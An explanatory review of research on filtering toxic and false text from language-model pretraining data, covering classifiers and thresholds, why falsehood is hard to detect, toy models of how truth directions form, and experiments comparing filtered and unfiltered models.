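# Whether filtering false or toxic text from pretraining helps or hurts control over a model's truthfulness

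## What is filtered and what control over truthfulness means

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted text from the corpus on which a developer first trains a language model. Most of that corpus comes from the open web, so it contains abuse, pornography, spam, personal data and many false claims. Developers filter it mainly to get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, but also to keep the finished model from producing harmful text. Some researchers think filtering for the second purpose can backfire, because a model trained on almost no toxic or false text may be worse at recognising it, and its behaviour may be harder to correct later. Other experiments suggest the opposite. Most of the direct evidence concerns toxic text, meaning text that a classifier or human raters score as rude, hateful or abusive. It is much less clear whether that evidence applies to false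 text.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The algorithm repeats this step across a large corpus. For the open-weight model Beam, the corpus was 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

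Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives with text like that in its corpus, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Statements in the corpus aren't labeled as true or false, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, gives this as one reason models make factual errors.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests with good answers. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Beam's safety training, for instance, the judge passed an answer if it refused or redirected a harmful request, or if it answered a harmless one. Filtering happens before post-training,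 which therefore starts from whatever model the filtered corpus produced.

### Blocklists, classifiers and thresholds

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data into eight types, three of which matter most here.

The crudest filter is the blocklist, which removes any text containing a listed word, often a sexual term or slur. It takes almost no compute but ignores context. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention that a filter removes because it contains the term "self-harm".

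A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on labelled examples to score how toxic each text is. The developer picks a threshold and discards texts that score above it. The team behind the multilingual model *Apertus* (2025) set the threshold in each language to remove the 5% of documents with the highest scores. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) describes a filter that scores every sentence and discards a document when too large a share of its sentences exceeds the threshold.

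Quality filters remove far more text than either. Some are plain rules about length, repetition or the share of ordinary characters. Such rules and a filter for English cut the web pool for *Olmo 3* (2025) from 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. Others are classifiers. For the widely used FineWeb-Edu filter, a large model rated a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model, which needs little enough compute to run over a whole corpus, learned to imitate the ratings.

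Lowering a filter's threshold catches more toxic text but also removes more good text. In an invented example, a corpus of 10,000 pages contains 400 toxic ones. That is 4%, near the top of the range of 2.1% to 4.1% that Mendu and colleagues estimated for three web corpora. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags 280 of the toxic pages and 48 of the 9,600 clean ones, so 120 toxic pages stay in. At a threshold of 0.3, it flags 380 toxic pages and 576 clean ones. Only 20 toxic pages remain, but three fifths of the deleted pages were harmless. Recall (the share of toxic pages caught) has risen from 70% to 95%, and precision (the share of flagged pages that are toxic) has fallen from 85% to 40%. Precision falls this far because clean pages outnumber toxic ones 24 to 1, so wrongly flagging just 6% of the clean pages removes more of them than there are toxic pages in the whole corpus.

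Real filters have the same problem. On 491 web pages with expert labels, Mendu and colleagues found that Perspective API, a standard toxicity scorer, caught 51% of the toxic pages at its best threshold. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead flagged too much. Its classifier marked 4.7% of documents as harmful at a threshold of 3, but when a sample was re-annotated, 85% of the documents that had scored 3 received a lower score. The method tolerates these errors because it adds written reflections to flagged documents instead of deleting them, and a needless reflection on a harmless page does little damage, less than deleting the page would.

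Filters also don't remove text at random. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four common filters over web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the blocklist of sexual terms accounted for 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Explicit hate speech often passed the filters. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, but that figure overstates the error rate on ordinary text because the researchers deliberately picked many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed.

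### Filtering in 2026, and an early decision to filter less

Reflection's account of Beam gives a current example of how much text each filtering step removes. The company began with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents after removing exact duplicates. Excluding non-English text, removing near-duplicates then cut the pool from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion, rules cut it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. The company writes, "Every filtering decision trades corpus quality against token volume." It measures a filter's efficiency as the gain in the remaining text's average quality score divided by the fraction of tokens removed, so random deletion scores zero. Reflection also found that one standard set of rules would have removed 80% to 88% of its technical web text, so it wrote separate rules for mathematics, code and science.

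The same document has one paragraph on safety filtering. Reflection removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, deleted or masked personal data, and plans to use detectors for individual harms in future models. It lists no measures aimed at false statements. None of the eight filter types in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey targets false statements either. The survey is incomplete evidence about the industry, because the developers' reports for ten of the models it covers, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any filter for harmful text.

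*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta excluded some sites with much personal information but did not filter the datasets further. Meta gave three reasons: the model would be more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, aggressive filtering can accidentally erase demographic groups from the corpus, and the chat version would need fewer examples in safety tuning. A toxicity filter would probably have removed little text, since a classifier gave only about 0.2% of the documents a score of 0.5 or more. Meta did not train a filtered version for comparison, so its reasons explain its choice but are not experimental findings, though they include most of the argument that later experiments set out to test.

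### Why falsehood is harder to filter than toxicity

A classifier that knows nothing about the world can usually learn to spot toxic text from its wording, such as a slur or a threat. Wording rarely shows whether a sentence is true. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie was born in Kraków" have the same grammar and tone, so only a reader who knows her birthplace or looks it up can tell which one to delete.

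Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector could use style to spot false statements. They took articles from The New York Times, reversed some statements by adding or deleting words such as "not", and trained a leading detector of the time on examples of the altered articles. The detector was right 53% of the time, close to chance, when two negations per article were changed, and 65% of the time when six were. Yet a detector of the same type could tell with high accuracy when a machine had written a single sentence inside a human article. Style was useful for identifying who wrote the text but of very little use for judging whether it was true. News written by people shows a similar gap. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 result in which stylistic features separated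 hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78) but separated fake from real news poorly (0.46).

A fact-checker can do better because it uses knowledge. It splits a document into single claims, searches for evidence on each and judges whether the claim is true. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a checker built on GPT-4 and Google search reached an F1 of only 0.63 at finding false claims. Current models should do much better, but cost is a harder problem. At ten claims per document, checking Reflection's 97 billion documents would take nearly a trillion searches. The usual shortcut is to train a small classifier to imitate a large model's ratings, but that seems unpromising for fact-checking. The small models behind FineWeb-Edu and similar filters have 110 million parameters,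 which leaves little room for the facts they would need.

In practice, developers use proxies for truth, such as favouring pages that resemble a trusted reference corpus or repeating documents from reliable sources more often. These choices probably remove some false text, but they select for style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. A false page written in an encyclopaedic style would presumably also be more likely to be accepted.

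Classifiers can address part of the problem by detecting pages written solely to spread disinformation, because topic and intent affect the wording. The best filter that Mendu and colleagues trained scored an F1 of 0.91 on sexual content but only 0.61 on what they term ideological harm, a category that covers health disinformation, pseudoscience and political radicalisation. Their scheme also has to spare pages that discuss a false belief without promoting it, such as an article on why some people think the Earth is flat. A developer would want to keep such a page, even though it may contain more false sentences than a page of propaganda.

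Even with a perfect falsehood filter, a model would still give many false answers, because it also invents errors that no one wrote. The research paper accompanying OpenAI's article *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the statistical objective of pretraining leads to errors even when the corpus contains none. The proof links writing to classification. If a model cannot tell valid statements from random errors in an equal mixture of the two, it will also produce errors when it writes. For example, a person's name does not predict their birthday, so if 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus occur exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This argument excludes degenerate models, such as one that always answers "I don't know". Post-training and evaluation can also cause errors by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance, as *Understanding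 Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Filtering false text can directly reduce only the errors that the model learned from the corpus, such as popular misconceptions.

### What a model writes, what it recognises and what it can be made to do

Studies of filtering measure three different quantities, and much of the apparent disagreement among them comes from treating one as a stand-in for another.

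| Quantity | How to test it for toxicity | How to test it for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| What the base model tends to write | Sample continuations and score them | Sample answers to questions that invite a misconception and count the true ones |
| What the model can recognise | See whether it separates toxic from harmless text | See whether it separates true from false statements |
| What people can make it do afterwards | Apply a prompt, steering or post-training, then measure the remaining toxicity and any loss of other abilities | Apply the same methods, then measure the gain in true answers and any loss of other abilities |

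Controllable truthfulness, in the bottom right cell, means how reliably prompts, steering or post-training can make a model say what is true, and how much they harm its other abilities. Meta's case for Llama 2 involves all three rows. The benchmark results for its base models describe what they tend to write, and Meta speculated that light filtering might explain their unimpressive toxicity scores. The remark about hate speech classification concerns recognition, and the one about fewer safety examples concerns control. A model could do badly on the first and well on the other two. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured each separately on the same set of models and found that the three did not rise and fall together.

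A model may carry a distinction internally that its answers do not reflect. Researchers look for such distinctions with probes. As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether a text is, for example, toxic or harmless, or true or false. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) trained a logistic regression probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts, then tested it on new ones. Li and colleagues used 8,960 texts with human toxicity labels and trained a separate probe for every attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens. A probe that does well on new texts shows that the activations contain the distinction in a form a simple classifier can detect, but not that the model uses it when writing.

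A linear probe also yields a direction in activation space along which the two classes separate best. If the classes are true and false statements, researchers call it a truth direction. To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, so that an activation x becomes x + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a version of steering first developed to reduce false answers. It changes only the heads whose probes score best. They applied it to 30 heads, with strengths of 4, 8 or 12. A larger α changes the behaviour more but also does more damage elsewhere, especially where the direction for one feature overlaps with the directions for others. Researchers call this overlap entanglement, and it is the main reason to think that the contents of a corpus could affect how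 well steering works later.

### Two opposed expectations

Pretraining rewards a model for imitating its corpus, so one might expect abuse in the corpus to lead to abusive output, and misinformation to lead to false answers. On this view, the remedy is to remove such text before training. The developers of the hate and profanity classifiers filter text to "prevent LLMs from seeing (and hence, learning) such content", and Wang and colleagues cite misinformation in the corpus as a reason to use high-quality text.

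The other expectation is that a model needs exposure to false or toxic text to learn to reject it. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained without toxic text does not form a clear concept of toxicity, so later training has little to work with. For falsehood, the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists a lack of negative examples among the causes of error, because models not exposed to incorrect or misleading statements can fail to recognise common misconceptions. The argument has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, the corpus only needs to contain false statements, since context may show that they are false. In the stronger form, the false statements also need labels, because without them training teaches the model to imitate false statements like any other text.

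## Toy models of how truth and toxicity come to be represented

Real text varies in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which property of a corpus made a model represent truth or toxicity as it does. Some researchers therefore train very small transformers on artificial text in which they control how often each kind of example occurs. Li and colleagues did this to test whether a model represents a rare feature with a worse direction in activation space than a common one. Two other groups asked why a model trained only to predict text would separate true from false statements, and what its corpus must contain for that to happen.

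### Why rare features may be harder to steer

A model's activations at each layer have a fixed number of dimensions, usually a few thousand. Text has far more features than that, such as topics, grammatical forms and tones of voice. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, a network represents them all by using directions that aren't perpendicular to each other. As a result, the features interfere with each other, which is called entanglement.

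Li and colleagues give entanglement an exact measure. If v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, the feature's entanglement is

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over all other features j.

The product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so a feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. It is 0 when the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 when it coincides with one of them. The absolute value makes a cosine of −1 count as full overlap too, because steering towards one feature would then steer away from the other by the same amount.

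Steering along v_i with strength α therefore also moves the activations by α(v_i · v_j) along the direction of feature j. At a strength of 10, this unintended shift is 1 if the cosine is 0.1 and 8 if it is 0.8.

When N features share M dimensions and N exceeds M, some overlap is unavoidable. The Welch bound, a result from signal theory, limits how small the highest entanglement can be:

max E_i ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

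For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this gives √(8/44), or about 0.43. The bound restricts only the worst case, so a single feature can still be nearly perpendicular to the rest if the rest lie closer together. The training data could therefore affect which features overlap least.

To test this, Li and colleagues generated text from three Markov chains, which are rules for choosing the next token from the current one. The chains used the same four tokens, but each cycled through them by its own rule. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and the researchers counted each of the 12 sequences as a feature. They used a four-layer transformer whose activations had only four dimensions. They cut the data from one chain to various fractions of what the others supplied, trained ten models on each mixture and used probes to find each feature's direction.

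When the rare chain supplied little text, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the other features' level of about 0.8. Li and colleagues suggest that toxicity in a filtered corpus is like the rare chain. The toxicity direction would then lie close to the directions of common, unrelated features, and strong steering against toxicity would damage those features. They then tested this prediction in Olmo-1B, a small but real language model.

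The toy model supports only a modest version of the argument. More data removed the rare chain's disadvantage, but an entanglement of 0.8 is still far above the bound of 0.43, and most of any push along one direction would also act along another. The experiment also varied only frequency. In real text, toxicity occurs with anger, slang and certain topics, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that such correlations also affect how features are arranged. In one of its models, which compresses and reconstructs text, the 522 most frequent words could overlap in a way that used their correlations, while another 4,073 words depended on a non-linear step that filters out interference. A high cosine between toxicity and anger might therefore result from the two occurring together, and not only from a lack of toxic examples.

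Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) report related evidence from real models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activations for the subject to its activations for the answer. They then used the map to edit the subject's activations and change the model's answer, for instance from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis. They counted a relation as nearly linear when such edits worked more than 90% of the time. Relations reached this level once their subjects and answers had appeared together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it made little difference whether these occurrences came early or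 late in training.

Correct answers did not always depend on this linear structure. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation appeared together in the corpus only about 21 times on average. This gives some support to the idea that a model can answer correctly about a rare fact and still be hard to steer on it. The evidence is correlational, though, because nobody removed facts from the corpus and retrained the models.

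Filtering may do less harm at scale than the Markov-chain experiment suggests if the number of occurrences matters more than their share of the corpus. If 2% of a ten-trillion-token corpus is toxic, a filter that catches 95% of the toxic text still leaves 10 billion toxic tokens. The thresholds for facts may not hold for toxicity, but a filtering experiment on a small corpus could easily exaggerate the harm. Li and colleagues' toy model can't show whether count or share matters more, because adding text from the rare chain raised both.

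### Why a model would track truth

Toxicity affects which words come next, so a model has an obvious reason to represent it. It is less obvious why a model would represent truth, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text whether or not the text is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the claim about the moon landing as false can therefore better predict what follows.

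As a check, they used MAVEN-FACT, a collection of articles in which annotators judged whether each event had happened. Of the 71,274 event mentions that annotators were certain about, 2.09% were labeled "certain-false". If these were spread randomly across articles, both mentions would be certain-false in 0.044% of same-article pairs. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This is weaker support than it seems. The labels follow an older scheme called FactBank, in which "certain-false" means that the text presents an event as not having happened. An accurate article about a cancelled merger could contain several such events without making any false statements. The check therefore shows that denied events cluster, whereas the hypothesis requires false statements to cluster.

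The toy corpus turns the hypothesis into an exact rule. Each example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, which stand for a subject, its attribute, another subject and that subject's attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a share ρ of the examples, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are drawn at random from A possible attributes.

Suppose that a model has memorised all the correct attributes and now has to predict y′. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. If A is large, a model that ignores whether y was correct does best by giving the correct y′ a probability of about ρ and spreading the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all attributes. Its loss is −log₂ρ on true examples and log₂A − log₂(1 − ρ) on false ones. A model that has checked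 y can be certain on true examples, where its loss is 0. On false examples it can only guess, and its loss is log₂A. Weighting the two differences by how often each case occurs gives the average saving from tracking truth:

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no event with probability ρ is.

| Share of true examples | Average saving per example (bits) | Saving on each false example (bits) |
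|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 10 |
| 100% | 0 | no false examples |

A model gains less from tracking truth as the corpus gets cleaner, but the gain shrinks more slowly than the amount of false text. Going from 99% to 99.9% true cuts the number of false examples by a factor of ten but the average gain by only a factor of seven, because a model that treats all text as true does worse on each false example as false examples get rarer.

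These savings assume that the two attributes in an example are always both correct or both random. The clustering in MAVEN-FACT is much weaker. Based on its figures, knowing whether one event is certain-false saves only about 0.0003 bits when predicting whether another event in the same article is also certain-false, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always matched. Small savings can add up over the many statements in a long document, but the incentive is probably much stronger in the toy model than in real text.

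### How the toy model separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a one-layer network simple enough to analyse by hand. Its attention takes a plain average over all the tokens so far. Layer normalisation then rescales every activation vector to the same length. Training adjusts only one matrix, which determines what each token adds to the average.

After training, the token for France adds a signal that predicts "Paris" and subtracts the signal for France itself. The token for Paris adds the signal for France and subtracts the prediction "Paris", so the signals cancel when the two tokens appear together. If the text pairs France with Rome instead, four separate signals remain, because Rome adds the signal for Italy and subtracts the prediction "Rome". The activation vector is therefore longer than after a true statement.

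Layer normalisation turns this difference in length into a direction that a probe can find. Dividing a vector by its length shrinks long vectors more, so any component that is the same in every example ends up larger after a true statement than after a false one. The component that marks a token's position in the text is one example. If this component and all four signals have strength 1, the vector at the attribute token has length √2 after a true statement and √3 after a false one. After rescaling, the position component is 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold separates the two. The same rescaling makes the network's prediction of the next attribute more confident after a true statement. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without layer normalisation, no linear probe on the attribute token could separate true from false in this network.

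The circuit treats an attribute as true only if it matches the one the network memorised, which is the one that appeared most often with that subject in the corpus. If the corpus usually gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the circuit would treat "Canberra" as false.

### How much false text the toy needs

The researchers then trained the whole network, including attention and the vectors that represent each token. They used 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a corpus in which 99% of the examples were true. The network learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches of 128 examples, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after a false statement. A probe could tell true from false only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. This change was abrupt, and at about the same time the network became less confident in its predictions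 after false statements.

Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the share of true text, which is the closest any of these toy models comes to testing a filter for falsehood. A higher share delayed the separation but did not prevent it, even when 99.9% of the examples were true. A standard-length run contains 6.4 million examples, so at that rate the network was trained on only about 6,400 false ones, or 12 to 13 per subject. The separation was absent only when all the text was true.

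The simplified theory does not predict this failure. With attention fixed as an average, the circuit forms even when every training example is true, because the cancelling signals are a by-product of learning the true pairs. The resulting network can separate true statements from false ones without training on any false ones. In the mathematical analysis, false examples contribute almost nothing to the training signal.

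Trainable attention changes this. If every example is true, the first subject and attribute carry no information about the second attribute and only add noise to the prediction. Training therefore shifts attention to the current subject, and the earlier subject and attribute no longer affect the activations the network uses to make its prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues derive this shift for a simple form of attention, but they don't have a theory of why so few false examples are enough to prevent it.

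Taken at face value, this is good news for filtering. In the toy model, a truth direction would form even if a filter left only one false statement in a thousand, which is far better than any real filter can now do. The delay in forming it could still matter for subjects that come up rarely, since the model may not see enough text about them before training ends.

However, the toy model varies the amount of false text but keeps it perfectly clustered. A real filter that deletes the worst pages removes the clusters of false statements and leaves isolated errors in otherwise reliable text. An isolated error is little help in predicting whether the next sentence is true, so filtering could weaken the incentive to track truth faster than the table suggests. A toy model with looser clustering could test this fairly easily.

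The experiment also measured recognition, not control. A probe could separate true from false at 99.9%, but the researchers did not steer these networks or compare how cleanly the truth direction was separated from other features. With a single relation and few competing features, the truth direction had little to be entangled with. The result therefore does not contradict Li and colleagues' toy model, because a rare feature can have a direction that a probe finds easily and still be hard to change without side effects.

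### Signs of the same process in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual claims, such as where people were born or which languages they speak. They paired true claims with true ones and false with false, again making 99% of the pairs true, and trained small, more standard transformers. The networks first memorised the facts, then developed a linear encoding of truth and became less confident after false claims. By the end, the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. Each network saw only one kind of relation, so the experiment does not show that a truth direction learned from birthplaces would work for languages.

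They also tested Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on ordinary text. The model read sentences about which languages people speak, then had to complete another. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that language models tend to continue whatever pattern they find in a prompt, including two wrong answers in a row.

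A linear classifier separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B. To steer the model, the researchers computed a "truth direction" by subtracting the average activations for false sentences from those for true ones, then added three times this difference at layer 11. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, so the truth direction affects what the model writes. Because the test used only one version of the model, it can't show how the direction depends on the share of false text in the corpus.

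In a larger model, the two phases overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues examined checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B, which are versions saved at different points in training. They gave each checkpoint factual statements preceded by either true or false context, and measured how well a probe could distinguish true from false context, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Statements completed correctly | Probe score |
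|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 (end) | 88% | 0.83 |

Recognition improved while the model was still memorising facts, perhaps because it kept encountering new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia. The separation builds up gradually over many layers, so large models probably use a different circuit from the toy model's.

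Newer results suggest that progress is also unsteady. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether checkpoints of Olmo 3 answer according to what is true or what sounds true. Their prompts gave examples that were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asked about a claim with a surprising answer, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Performance repeatedly rose and collapsed during pretraining, although scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. A related test checked whether the model does a sum or continues a pattern in the preceding answers. On that test, the 32-billion-parameter version went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 82% within 40 billion tokens.

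Wen and colleagues think that shallow and general ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may decide which prevails. Averaging several checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. If a researcher compares one checkpoint of a filtered model with one of an unfiltered model, a difference in how well they recognise truth could therefore come from when training stopped rather than from the filtering.

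### Truthful sources as a group

Ravfogel and colleagues deliberately gave their model no clue to truth except the facts themselves. In real text, the source is also a clue. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argue that models learn about truth largely by learning about sources. No single source is right about everything, but sources that tend to be right may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model can group these sources into what the paper calls a truthful persona. When it recognises this persona in a text, it continues with statements that such sources would make, even on subjects where it has not seen that particular source.

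The incentive is the same as in the co-occurrence hypothesis. The general idea, according to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, is that a speaker's traits and values persist across documents, so inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict.

Joshi and colleagues found signs of such a persona in Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that invites common misconceptions, and tested it on other questions from the benchmark. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, although the training questions contained no facts that would help with the test questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not raise it. Human raters saw a smaller increase, from 32% to 58%. Some of the improvement may be superficial, because many of the questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

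To find out what the corpus has to contain, they built an artificial one out of arithmetic. Every line names a source and gives an equation with an invented operator. Each operator has a true and a false meaning. In a simple case, the true meaning is addition and the false one is subtraction, so for 3 and 2 the true result is 5 and the false result is 1. Truthful sources used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones used it at most 20% of the time.

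The researchers compared two kinds of corpus. In one, some sources were truthful about every operator and others about none, so the truthful sources formed a group. In the other, each source was truthful about its own set of operators, so whether it was right about one operator did little to predict whether it was right about another. They trained a four-layer transformer on each corpus. They then trained a probe on half of the operators to predict, before the model gave its answer, whether the answer would be true, and tested the probe on the other half. The probe did better when the truthful sources formed a group, whether there were 8 operators or 20. Without a group, its results varied much more from run to run.

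They then tested whether the model could predict a source's truthfulness on an operator it had not seen that source use. Some sources appeared with only three of four operators, and the model had to continue their equations for the fourth. When the corpus contained a group of sources that were truthful throughout, the model gave true answers for a new source that had been truthful on the other three operators, and false answers for one that had been untruthful. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new source, because it matched its answers to those of the most similar source, which had been wrong about the fourth operator. The corpus did include true answers for that operator, but from sources with a different record on the other three.

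So the true statements in a corpus need something in common across subjects. Without it, the model has no basis for treating them as one kind, even if the corpus contains both true and false statements. The comparison is imperfect because the corpora without a truthful group also contained fewer true equations. But the smaller number of true equations alone can't easily explain the wrong answers for the most truthful source, because those answers follow the pattern of resemblance between sources.

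In a further test, probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model's last layer, whichever kind of source the line named. Their accuracy was 92% to 100% for the true answer and 79% to 96% for the false one, compared with at most 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model apparently computes both answers and then selects the one that fits the source. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this may explain why fine-tuning for truthfulness works, since it only has to change which answer the model selects rather than teach it new ones.

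On this view, the effect of a filter depends on which sources it removes. A filter that deletes conspiracy sites and keeps encyclopaedias leaves the truthful sources as a recognisable group and gives the model fewer false answers to select from. A filter that selects for style, as quality filters partly do, keeps well-written misinformation, so formal style becomes a less reliable clue for the model about whether a text is true. Joshi and colleagues did not test filtering, so these are only predictions from their hypothesis.

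### What random errors and tiny models leave out

In Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, false attributes are drawn uniformly at random, so the correct attribute is always the most common one for its subject. In real text, many pages make the same false claim about vaccines or a historical figure, often with the same supporting arguments, and a model can learn these claims as easily as facts. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, finds that small models preferred correct answers to random errors but mostly not to errors that followed a single rule. The finding that 0.1% of false text is enough may therefore hold for scattered mistakes but not for popular misconceptions.

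Joshi and colleagues' false answers are consistent, but only the researchers' label makes one meaning of an operator true and the other false. Both meanings are equally hard to compute, and the model would learn the same two groups of sources if the labels were swapped. Real facts constrain each other. For example, a town in Bavaria is also in Germany, and a person who died in 1950 did not vote in 1960. A model could use such connections to work out which group is right, but neither toy setup allows this. The sources in the arithmetic corpus also have explicit names, whereas a model reading the web often has to infer who is writing.

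Both toy models treat truth as a single thing, which may not hold in real models. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) cites recent work in which Ying and colleagues argue that models have several truth directions, some general and some specific to a domain. Joshi and colleagues' probes worked better on economics than on stereotypes. If truth directions are partly domain-specific, filtering out medical misinformation could change how a model represents medical truth without changing how it represents historical truth.

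The models' small size also matters. Representing 12 features in four dimensions requires heavy compression, and Li and colleagues say they have not worked out how the effect depends on the number of features and dimensions. A larger model has more dimensions but also represents more features, and nobody knows how many. None of the toy networks went through post-training, so they can't show whether a difference that arises in pretraining would survive it.

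The toy models also give a reason to be careful about applying results on toxicity to falsehood. The entanglement argument should apply to any feature that is rare in the corpus, but the truth circuit, unlike slur recognition, depends on facts the model has already memorised. A filter that removes accurate text along with false text may be the greater danger for recognising falsehoods, because it would leave the model with nothing to compare a false statement with.

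## Models pretrained with and without toxicity filters

Researchers test a filter's effect by pretraining the same language model on filtered and unfiltered text. Each version needs its own pretraining run, so the models are small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and researchers have usually trained each version only once. In all of these experiments, removing toxic text reduced toxic output. In the largest, it also made models slightly worse at identifying toxicity. That counts against filtering only if such models are also harder to correct, which the experiment did not test.

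### How far filtering lowers toxic output

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. They had each model write 25 continuations of each of 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web, and counted how often Perspective rated at least one of the 25 as toxic.

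| Filter threshold | Documents kept | Toxic output after toxic prompts | Toxic output after harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

More than half of the total reduction came from removing the first 15% of documents. The strictest filter removed most of the corpus, but the model still often continued a toxic prompt with more toxic text. These figures probably understate what filtering achieved, because Perspective often rated harmless text as toxic. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the continuations with very high scores to be harmless. Among the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

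The model trained with the strictest filter predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Filtering lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, from 50.1% to 34.9%. It also raised the model's prediction error by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Compared with the smaller unfiltered model, the filtered model was slightly better on the least toxic documents but much worse on the most toxic ones. This suggests that the filter weakened the model in general and also made it less familiar with toxic text in particular.

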